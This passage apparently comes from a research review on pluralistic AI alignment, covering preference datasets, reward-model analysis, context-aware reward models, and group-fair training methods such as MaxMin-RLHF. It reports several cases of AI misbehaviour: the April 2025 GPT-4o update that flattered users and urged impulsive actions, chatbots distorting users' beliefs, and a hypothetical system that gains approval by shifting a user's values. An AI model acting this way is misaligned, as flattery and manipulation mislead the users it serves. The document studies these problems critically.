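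The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The team told raters to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which is almost the opposite of what OpenAI asked its contractors to do for InstructGPT. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. The median person held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

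The raters were less representative than the survey participants. All of them had to know some English, 69% of those in India were men, and graduates were heavily overrepresented. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

### What raters reward

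*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for trying to work out what a dataset's raters were rewarding, without deciding in advance what to look for. The method converts both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair.

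A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model checks the description on new examples, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for length. The features give about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing.

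The method separates what a dataset could measure from what its raters preferred. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same request to talk about their values, but the models' answers in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that the way developers generate answers limits what they can learn from raters.

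Raters in different datasets also had opposite preferences about refusals. In Anthropic's 2022 data, an answer that complied with a violent or illegal request was 14 percentage points less likely to win when the other answer refused. On LMArena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and found that in many of them, users had chosen an unsafe answer over a correct refusal of a toxic request.

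Anthropic's crowdworkers were looking for harmful replies, while LMArena's visitors enter any prompt they like and vote for the answer they prefer. Neither result shows what people in general think about refusals. But developers often mix such datasets, and the difference in aims then becomes hidden context.

Movva and colleagues tested the effect of cleaning the data. They trained one reward model on the original LMArena votes. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, it scored only 8.9%. They then reversed up to 1,000 votes on the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A model trained on the new labels scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not clearly change. The same correction moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points in LMArena's public ranking of chatbots.

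The team calls the original votes misaligned, and few people would want a chatbot to follow them. Still, the researchers overruled these users; they did not discover that the users secretly preferred refusals. In Coyne's terms, this treats raters as extensions of the designers' judgement. The method's advantage is that a developer can show which 1,000 votes it reversed and explain why, whereas outsiders can check neither the changes nor the reason when filtering is hidden.

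A feature's name can also misrepresent what raters respond to. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that raters disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked about something else. A reward model trained on these choices could penalise answers for mentioning sustainability even where it is relevant.

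Because Community Alignment records who made each choice, Movva and colleagues could also look for features on which individuals differ. The most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people favoured lists, but the team estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference was stable enough that learning it alone from up to 16 of a person's conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

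### Telling values from noise and from different readings

When 100 raters split 70–30 on which of two answers is more helpful, the totals cannot show whether the raters chose partly by chance, understood "helpful" differently, or wanted different things from a chatbot.

Repeating the question is the simplest check. If every rater picks A with a probability of 0.7, the chance that a given person makes the same choice twice is

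0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If 70 people always prefer A and 30 always prefer B, everyone repeats their choice when asked again. If all 100 instead choose independently each time, with a 70% chance of picking A, about 58% of choices are repeated. Real results would usually fall between 58% and 100%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people do not just remember their answer, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. The gap should not be too long, because people can change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, since people who are forced to choose may record a preference they don't have. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shows whether an answer depends on the phrasing.

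Asking raters the same question again cannot show whether they disagree because they hold different values or because they read the question differently, since both produce stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters who could each be consistent while taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive, or easy to act on. The developer can ask about these qualities separately. If nearly everyone agrees that answer A is more informative and answer B more supportive, the split over which is more helpful comes from how raters interpret "helpful" or weigh the two qualities. The developer can then state which quality "helpful" refers to and ask again. If the split disappears, the wording caused at least part of the disagreement. But a fixed definition tells raters which quality to count, so to find out whether they also differ in values, the developer has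 to ask which answer the chatbot should give.

Researchers can compare groups of raters using differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to find questions that people from two groups answer differently even when their overall ability is the same. Researchers could similarly take raters from two countries who judge a chatbot's accuracy, clarity and tone alike, and check whether their ratings of "helpfulness" still differ. If they do, the word probably means something different to each group. Interviews with 10 to 20 raters can then show what each group meant by it.

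How people interpret a term can't always be separated from what they value. Someone may take "helpful" to mean supportive because they think a chatbot's purpose is to provide support. A clearer definition would make this person's ratings agree with everyone else's, but it would remove the disagreement from the data without resolving it.

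## Studies of context: situation, culture and time

A person may have a good reason to prefer different answers on different days. A nurse who asks about the side effects of ibuprofen at work may want a full technical list. The same nurse may want three plain sentences, including when to call a doctor, when at home with a feverish child. A programmer may want code without commentary during the day and a patient explanation of a blood test in the evening.

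Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, used the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many comparisons, perhaps most, are non-basic. A doctor and a layperson may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice about etiquette varies from place to place.

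### One person, two situations

Suppose the nurse picks the technical list (A) over the short answer (B) nine times in ten on the ward, but picks B nine times in ten at home. The preference is steady within each situation. But the usual training record contains only the prompt and the two answers, so the dataset contains both wins for A and wins for B on the same question from the same person. The table shows what a reward model would learn from this data under the Bradley–Terry formula.

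| Source of the comparisons | Share choosing A | Score gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ward only | 90% | +2.2 |
| Home only | 10% | −2.2 |
| Half from each, place not recorded | 50% | 0 |
| Four fifths from the ward, place not recorded | 74% | +1.05 |

In the third row, the model learns that the answers are equally good, which is false in both places. In the fourth, it learns that A is better, but only because more of the comparisons came from the ward. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, training would make A about 35,000 times as likely as B, so the parent at home would almost never get the short answer. Because the place is hidden context, the nurse's ratings from work outweigh the same nurse's ratings from home. A filter for inconsistent raters might even remove the nurse's ratings, along with those of people who score identical greetings at random.

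### Reward models that read the situation

A context-conditioned reward model receives some extra text, z, along with the prompt and the answer. This text may be a sentence about what matters, a description of the situation, a user profile or a list of the user's earlier comparisons. Training uses the ordinary loss with z added to both scores:

Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w | z) − r(x, y_l | z))]

If z says "on the ward" or "at home", the model can learn a gap of +2.2 for one and −2.2 for the other.

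Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which a model can do well only by using the situation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote pairs of situations that reverse which of the same two answers is preferred. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better draft covers vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition. The team then trained an existing reward model further on about 34,000 examples, most from this dataset.

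| Model | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| After further training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The team had designed the examples so that the right choice was easy to see once the context was known, and people who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time. The new model was 78.7% accurate on another group's dataset. Models also sometimes ignored the context. When the context was an instruction to score bad answers higher, the new model still agreed with the ordinary preference on 52% of real users' votes from a chatbot comparison site. A model that followed the instruction would have agreed on far fewer than half.

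Pitis and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong such a model can be. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers, c the true situation and ĉ the model's guess at it. Δ̂ is the model's estimate of the difference:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it knew the situation. The second is the change in its estimate when it guesses the situation wrongly. If models judge well once they know the situation, a developer may gain more by paying raters to describe the situation than by paying for more comparisons.

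Later tests suggest that reward models are less accurate with a long description of a user than with a short one. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models about 200 statements of a simulated user's values and four of the user's preferred style. The best model chose the right answer about 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when it saw only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because the team had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes with those statements. When values and style conflicted, the models tended to follow style. Without a profile, they tended to favour secular values and long, confident answers.

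A model may also use a person's past comparisons without learning what the person liked. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put earlier comparisons into the prompts of reward models, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the subjects a user had asked about.

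Their remedy writes each past comparison into a small set of the model's weights, W, before it scores anything new:

W_new = W_old + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here the two k's are the model's internal summaries of the answers, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the model can no longer treat the two histories alike. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives.

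### System prompts, memory and locale

A deployed chatbot gets some of its context from the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. The business that built the product writes this prompt. It can include the product's purpose and usual audience, such as hospital staff, but not the fact that today's user is off duty and worried about a child.

A stored fact about a user may be true but irrelevant to the request. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. When the models wrote their own answers, they got both right in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and they used the preference both times in 71% to 92%.

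In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although some coffee drinkers would welcome the advice. A language model judged all the written answers, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Shortening the list of memories did not solve the problem. A stricter instruction helped more when models chose among ready-made replies than when they wrote their own.

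Many systems have no such memory and must infer preferences from earlier sessions. *CUPID* (2025) tested ten models on this task. More than half of what each model inferred was wrong, and each missed over a third of the user's preferences. Stated preferences are more useful. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that an AI judge predicted PRISM participants' ratings more accurately when its prompt included descriptions of what they wanted.

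A locale setting identifies a user's language or country, which helps with spelling, currency and local law but reveals little about the user's values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach by telling a model "The user is from [country]". This brought the model's answers only 1.4% to 6.3% closer to the country's measured values, a change too small to distinguish from chance. One Japanese participant in the same project described Japanese society as valuing harmony but said individual expression mattered more to them personally, a difference that a locale setting would have hidden.

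None of these sources can restore context that was missing from the training data. If the reward model learned to always score long answers higher, a system prompt instruction to answer briefly has to counteract that training.

### Preferences across countries and languages

Reward models trained mostly on one population do not reliably transfer to others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on ten cultures, each in its own language, by having them pick the culturally appropriate answer from four. The best model averaged 76.5%, with scores from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. Models did worse in languages with less training text, and questions about values were the hardest. The models also relied heavily on surface cues, such as an explicit mention of the culture. The test measures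 whether a model recognises what suits a culture, which is easier than predicting what a particular person there would prefer.

Agarwal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models built for Hindi or Arabic speakers write the language well but still reflect American values. One response is to adapt a general reward model to each country, as *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does with PRISM ratings from seven countries. PRISM has too few participants from most countries for this approach, with nine from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe.

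### PLURAL: from a survey to comparisons

PLURAL takes its values from the Integrated Values Survey, in which trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The first release covers 20 countries, with 100 respondents from each, matched to that country's population by sex, age and education. Agarwal and colleagues kept the questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped those about facts or personal habits.

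For each respondent and group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details and survey answers and generated five requests for advice, each with one answer that fit the person's views and one that opposed them. A second step expanded the answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

The team then used DPO to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. They tested these models on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which measured nine cultural dimensions among middle managers in 62 societies. The models' distance from their target country's scores fell by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). The team also trained models on the Community Alignment choices that Indian and Brazilian raters had made. Training on these choices helped moderately for India but not for Brazil,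 so collecting comparisons in a country does not guarantee that they reflect its values.

The team also asked 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. The evaluators chose the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's about 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. Most evaluators in India and Brazil were young men, and the researchers had picked the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most.

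The main weakness of the PLURAL dataset is that a model guessed which chatbot answers survey respondents would prefer, based on their stated beliefs, and no person compared the answers. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the "preferred" answer firmly advises against it. Someone who told an interviewer that they would never join such a strike might still want a chatbot to set out the risks on both sides. The prompt used to generate the data ruled out such an answer by instructing the model to "take sides" and not to sound neutral. PLURAL assumes that everyone wants a chatbot to share their values, although PRISM participants were divided on this.

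The number of comparisons also overstates the amount of human evidence, because all 500,000 depend on the survey answers of 2,000 people. The models that wrote the scenarios generated the remaining details about life in each country. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples and found that 98% matched the survey answers, but they found Western names in a Malaysian scene and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Still, with equal amounts of data, comparisons based on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while those based on invented Indian personas reduced it by 7%.

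Training then removed most of the differences between countries. The differences among the five trained models were about 18% as large as those among the real country profiles. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, without DPO, raised this to as much as 30%, so the data contained differences that DPO did not preserve.

Even a model that matched a country's values perfectly would raise a problem. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, the dataset contains arguments for that view. Agarwal and colleagues leave others to decide what a chatbot should do with such values. They also warn that a model stereotypes users if it treats each one as the average citizen of their country.

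### Approval in the moment

Context also includes when someone gives a judgement. Users rate an answer seconds after reading it, usually before they know whether the advice worked.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of training on user feedback contributing to sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that in some cases memory makes the problem worse.

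OpenAI's tests relied on the same kind of approval. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

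The conflict between approval and later judgement extends beyond one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

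Few people press these buttons, and those who do may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the ratings could reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. A developer could learn more by asking the same users again after a few weeks, when they know how the advice turned out. But later judgement isn't always wiser, because people may regret good advice that failed through bad luck.

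### Values that training can influence

Asking a person again later creates another problem if the chatbot has changed them in the meantime. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob values each showing at −100 before the change and +100 after it.

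Suppose a developer trains the system to maximise Bob's approval at each moment. Over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system scores higher by changing Bob than by respecting his wishes. Using only his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob starts out as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in.

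Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many settings. The mathematics can't settle the matter, because the same numbers can describe a welcome change or an unwelcome one. If someone who disliked exercise grew to love it, for example, many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a complete theory of how to do so.

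### Updating models as norms change

Whole societies change their values too, and a model trained once may hold them back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it at each step:

M_new = (1 − λ) · M + λ · V

The assistant also pulls the user's values towards M, with a strength α. If the user's values move steadily by v per step, this formula implies that M settles at a distance v/λ behind them. With λ at 0.1, the assistant reflects the user's values from about ten steps ago, and a larger α pulls the user more strongly towards those earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that strong but fixed alignment can keep people from adapting when conditions change. They also describe a "trust trap", in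 which user and assistant agree with each other while both lose touch with the world. In the model, each environment is assumed to have a best set of values, so adapting to it looks good by definition.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to update a system without retraining it. The developer first uses a large set of comparisons to learn a few basic reward functions, for example one for care and one for respect for authority. Each person then needs only a short list of weights:

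R_n = w_n,1 · V_1 + w_n,2 · V_2 + … + w_n,K · V_K

The chatbot produces several candidate answers, and a "jury" of these personal reward models ranks them and votes under a published rule. Over time, the developer asks new people a few questions to learn their weights, without changing the basic functions.

Freedman tested this on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Models fitted to 20 comparisons each put pairs of answers in the right order 86% to 91% of the time. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers about gender equality and marriage. Freedman wrote each century's values by hand, so these results show that the procedure works as designed, but not whether it could follow real moral change. The basic functions are also fixed, so the procedure would miss a concern that none of them captures, however often the developer asked.

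New preferences may be worse than old ones. A jury could follow a passing fashion, an organised campaign, or opinions that chatbots themselves had spread. Freedman's method responds to values after they have changed, regardless of why they changed. If a chatbot shifts people's views and the developer then trains it on those views, the update will reinforce the chatbot's own influence.

Freedman replies that refusing to update is also a choice about values. If researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and aligned it to their own views, still using it today would impose the norms of that time on everyone. An open vote also lets outsiders see which jurors changed the result, which they can't see with a single reward model.

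A developer can reduce the effect of fashion by keeping jurors from several past rounds, at the price of a slower response. Freedman proves that the gap between the jury's values and the public's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) · δ/2

where ω is the number of rounds kept and δ is the most that values can move between rounds. With five rounds, a fad that lasts for one of them affects only a fifth of the jurors, but the jury may lag behind a lasting change by up to two rounds' worth of movement.

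Keeping old jurors gives little protection against steady manipulation, which can continue longer than any window. Tomašev and colleagues mention a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to weigh a person's past, present and expected future values together, but somebody would have to choose the weights. A more practical safeguard would be to include jurors who rarely use chatbots and check whether their values are changing in the same way as those of heavy users. If not, that would be a reason to investigate before updating, though heavy users may differ from other people for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

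## Training experiments: changing the raters and changing the method

Datasets such as PRISM and PluriHarms record how people disagree about chatbots, but they can't show how much of that disagreement reaches a trained model. To find out, researchers train several copies of the same model and change one thing at a time. Some experiments keep the method fixed and change who gives the ratings. Others change the method, usually so that it learns a separate reward for each group or person instead of one for everybody.

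### Same method, different raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1,095 people, including 563 living in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five answers, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

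All the prompts were about gender. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

According to the paper, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The supplement to the paper's longer version (2025) shows that this figure compares odds, so if half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Measured the same way, Black participants rated the answers 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, so if half of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of similar Black participants would. Conservatives rated the answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Political views and ethnicity made no clear difference to toxicity ratings, and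 country made no clear difference to any of the five ratings.

The team then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. They repeated this with seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' answers.

| Ratings used in training | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
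| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 5.0 percentage points higher |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.4 percentage points lower |

(These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5.)

Models trained on ratings from conservatives and Black participants scored lower on emotional awareness, even though these groups had rated the original answers higher for this quality. One possible reason is that when people find most answers emotionally aware, their ratings differ less from answer to answer, so a model has less to learn from. The scores also came from GPT-4o-mini, so a model could have learned exactly what Black participants wanted and still scored low. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts about 85% of the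 time on 50 answers, but the participants did not judge the models trained on their ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, but it only weakly indicates which group each model would please.

Members of the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore learned from conflicting judgments.

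Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality. Because each person saw a few randomly chosen answers, the two groups in a comparison rated partly different material. All seven models learned from the same ratings. Consistent results across the models make it unlikely that the findings are peculiar to one model, but they can't rule out chance differences in who took part or which answers they saw.

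Simulated raters make large samples possible, but large samples can make negligible effects statistically significant. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün (2026) trained a model on 50,000 comparisons from 5,000 simulated Americans and found that the more educated ones gained more from training. The effect of education was statistically significant, but at 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, it was far too small for a user to notice. The same language model, Llama 3, simulated the raters, was trained on their comparisons and scored the results.

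### How the ratings are combined

Ali and colleagues then varied how they used the ratings while keeping the raters fixed. The table shows how much each version lowered the toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the untrained models.

| Choice | Version | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Handling disagreement | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| | Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
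| | Take a majority vote | 0.158 |
| | Pick one rater's score | 0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |
| Rating scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points | 0.198 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. This gap of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and on men's. The training algorithm made an even larger difference. On data about both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another.

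Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters may be an essential safety signal, and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their results fit at least as well with a narrower explanation, that majority voting discards information about how strongly raters feel. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the models roughly three times as much data as a majority vote did, and the paper describes no attempt to match the amounts. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects strength of feeling. If three people rate an answer 5, 2 and 2 for toxicity, the average is 3 and the majority's score is 2.

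Averaging and majority voting both discard information about who dissented. The experiment therefore supports asking people how strongly they feel more than it supports any particular way of protecting minorities. A lower toxicity score also isn't evidence that minority raters had more influence, since they may have been the ones who found an answer harmless. The rating-scale result needs care too, because the team converted five-point ratings into the shorter scales and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, leaving that version with less data.

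### Average reward and worst-off reward

The methods above all fit one set of preferences to everybody, however the developer combines the ratings. Distributional reward models can show that people disagree, and Nash learning combines their preferences differently, but neither represents each group's preferences separately. Developers who use methods that do must still decide how to combine those preferences if everyone has to share one model.

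Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users like thorough explanations and 20% need short ones, and a developer knows how much each group values each of three possible answers, scored out of ten.

| Answer | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average reward | Reward of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Short summary, then details | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| One sentence | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

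A developer who maximises the average reward picks the long explanation, while one who maximises the reward of the worse-off group picks the summary followed by details. The second choice gives each majority member two points less and each minority member six points more.

The average depends on group size, so here the summary would score higher once the minority made up more than a quarter of users. Group size doesn't affect the worst-off rule, which would select the summary even if the minority were one user in a thousand. That protects people who have little effect on an average, but it can also impose a large loss on nearly everyone for a tiny gain to a few.

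The example also illustrates the objection that Shirali and colleagues raised to the worst-off rule. Adding 8 to each of the minority's scores makes them 9, 15 and 17 but changes none of its choices. The long explanation still has the highest average, at 9.0, compared with 8.6 for the summary. But the worst-off rule switches to the long explanation, because the worse-off group now gets 9 from it and only 7 from the summary. Any method that uses this rule has to set the starting point of each group's scale by some convention, and that convention affects who counts as badly off.

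### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-off rule into a training method. Its objective is

maximise over π:  min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward model for group u and the other symbols have their usual meaning.

The method first sorts raters into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Each rater joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to that rater's choices. The developer then refits each reward model to its own members' comparisons, reassigns the raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. After that, the developer trains the language model, adjusting it at each step to raise the reward of whichever group currently gets the lowest, so the targeted group can change between steps.

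Grouping raters by their choices requires a record of which comparisons came from the same rater, but no information about age, sex or ethnicity. This is an advantage because demographic groups are poor stand-ins for values. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that demographic labels are useful for defining and checking a population but shouldn't lead developers to assume that a group has one viewpoint. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups supports this. A weakness of grouping by choices is that a developer who asks for two groups will get two, even if the raters hold five distinct views or only one.

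Chakraborty and colleagues also tested training without separate groups. They had GPT-4 play raters with two different sets of preferences, then fitted a single reward model to mixtures of the two. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
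| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model useless for the smaller group. With a larger majority, its predictions for that group were wrong more often than right.

The grouping procedure sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds. The team then trained a model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original. In one of three tests, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward from evenly mixed data won 56.0% and 52.0%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the single-reward model won 55.1% and 45.1%. The other two tests also favoured MaxMin for the second group, but by smaller margins over the model trained on evenly mixed data. Each test used only 50 prompts,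 so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's simulated raters also followed explicit instructions about what to like, which makes them much easier to sort than people who waver.

Chakraborty and colleagues offer a proof, which they call an impossibility result, that a model trained on one reward must fall short of a model tailored to a single group by at least some minimum amount. That minimum grows as the group becomes more distinctive or makes up less of the data. No shared model, including one trained with MaxMin, can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things, so the proof is a better argument for separate models than for any particular compromise.

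*MPO* (2025) points out that training several reward models takes extra computation and that balancing competing goals makes reinforcement learning unstable.

### When the minority is very small

A worst-off rule can protect a group only if the developer knows what that group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an early MaxMin experiment in which most raters liked positive film reviews and the rest liked short ones. As they reduced the minority's share of the data, the trained model satisfied the minority's preference less well. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about a fifth of the data.

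This happens because MaxMin fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from group u. If a minority supplied 1% of 10,000 comparisons, N_u is 100 and this factor is 0.1. If the minority's reward model could learn from the whole dataset, the factor would be 0.01.

SharedRep-RLHF tries to capture part of that gain. It assumes that all groups care about the same few features of an answer but weigh them differently:

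r_u(x, y) = w_u,1 · f_1(x, y) + w_u,2 · f_2(x, y) + … + w_u,K · f_K(x, y)

The features f come from a layer of the reward model, which trains on everyone's comparisons. Only the weights w, which add up to one, differ between groups, so the minority's data has to determine K weights instead of a whole reward model. The developer still needs to know which group each rater belongs to, or sort the raters with MaxMin's procedure. The language model then trains under the worst-off rule as before, with a deduction for answers whose reward is uncertain.

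The team tested the method on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mostly wanted a "Socratic" style that leads the student with questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
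|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep did better for very small minorities, but on mathematics MaxMin overtook it once the minority reached 15%. This makes sense if sharing features helps a group with little data of its own but can hold back a group that has enough.

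Formulas generated all the preferences, and the researchers designed them so that the groups partly agreed. Both groups in the mathematics test gave correctness a weight of 20%, and both groups in the review test liked concise reviews to some extent. A real minority whose main concern never occurs to the majority would gain less, because the majority's comparisons would contain little information about that concern.

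### A reward for each person

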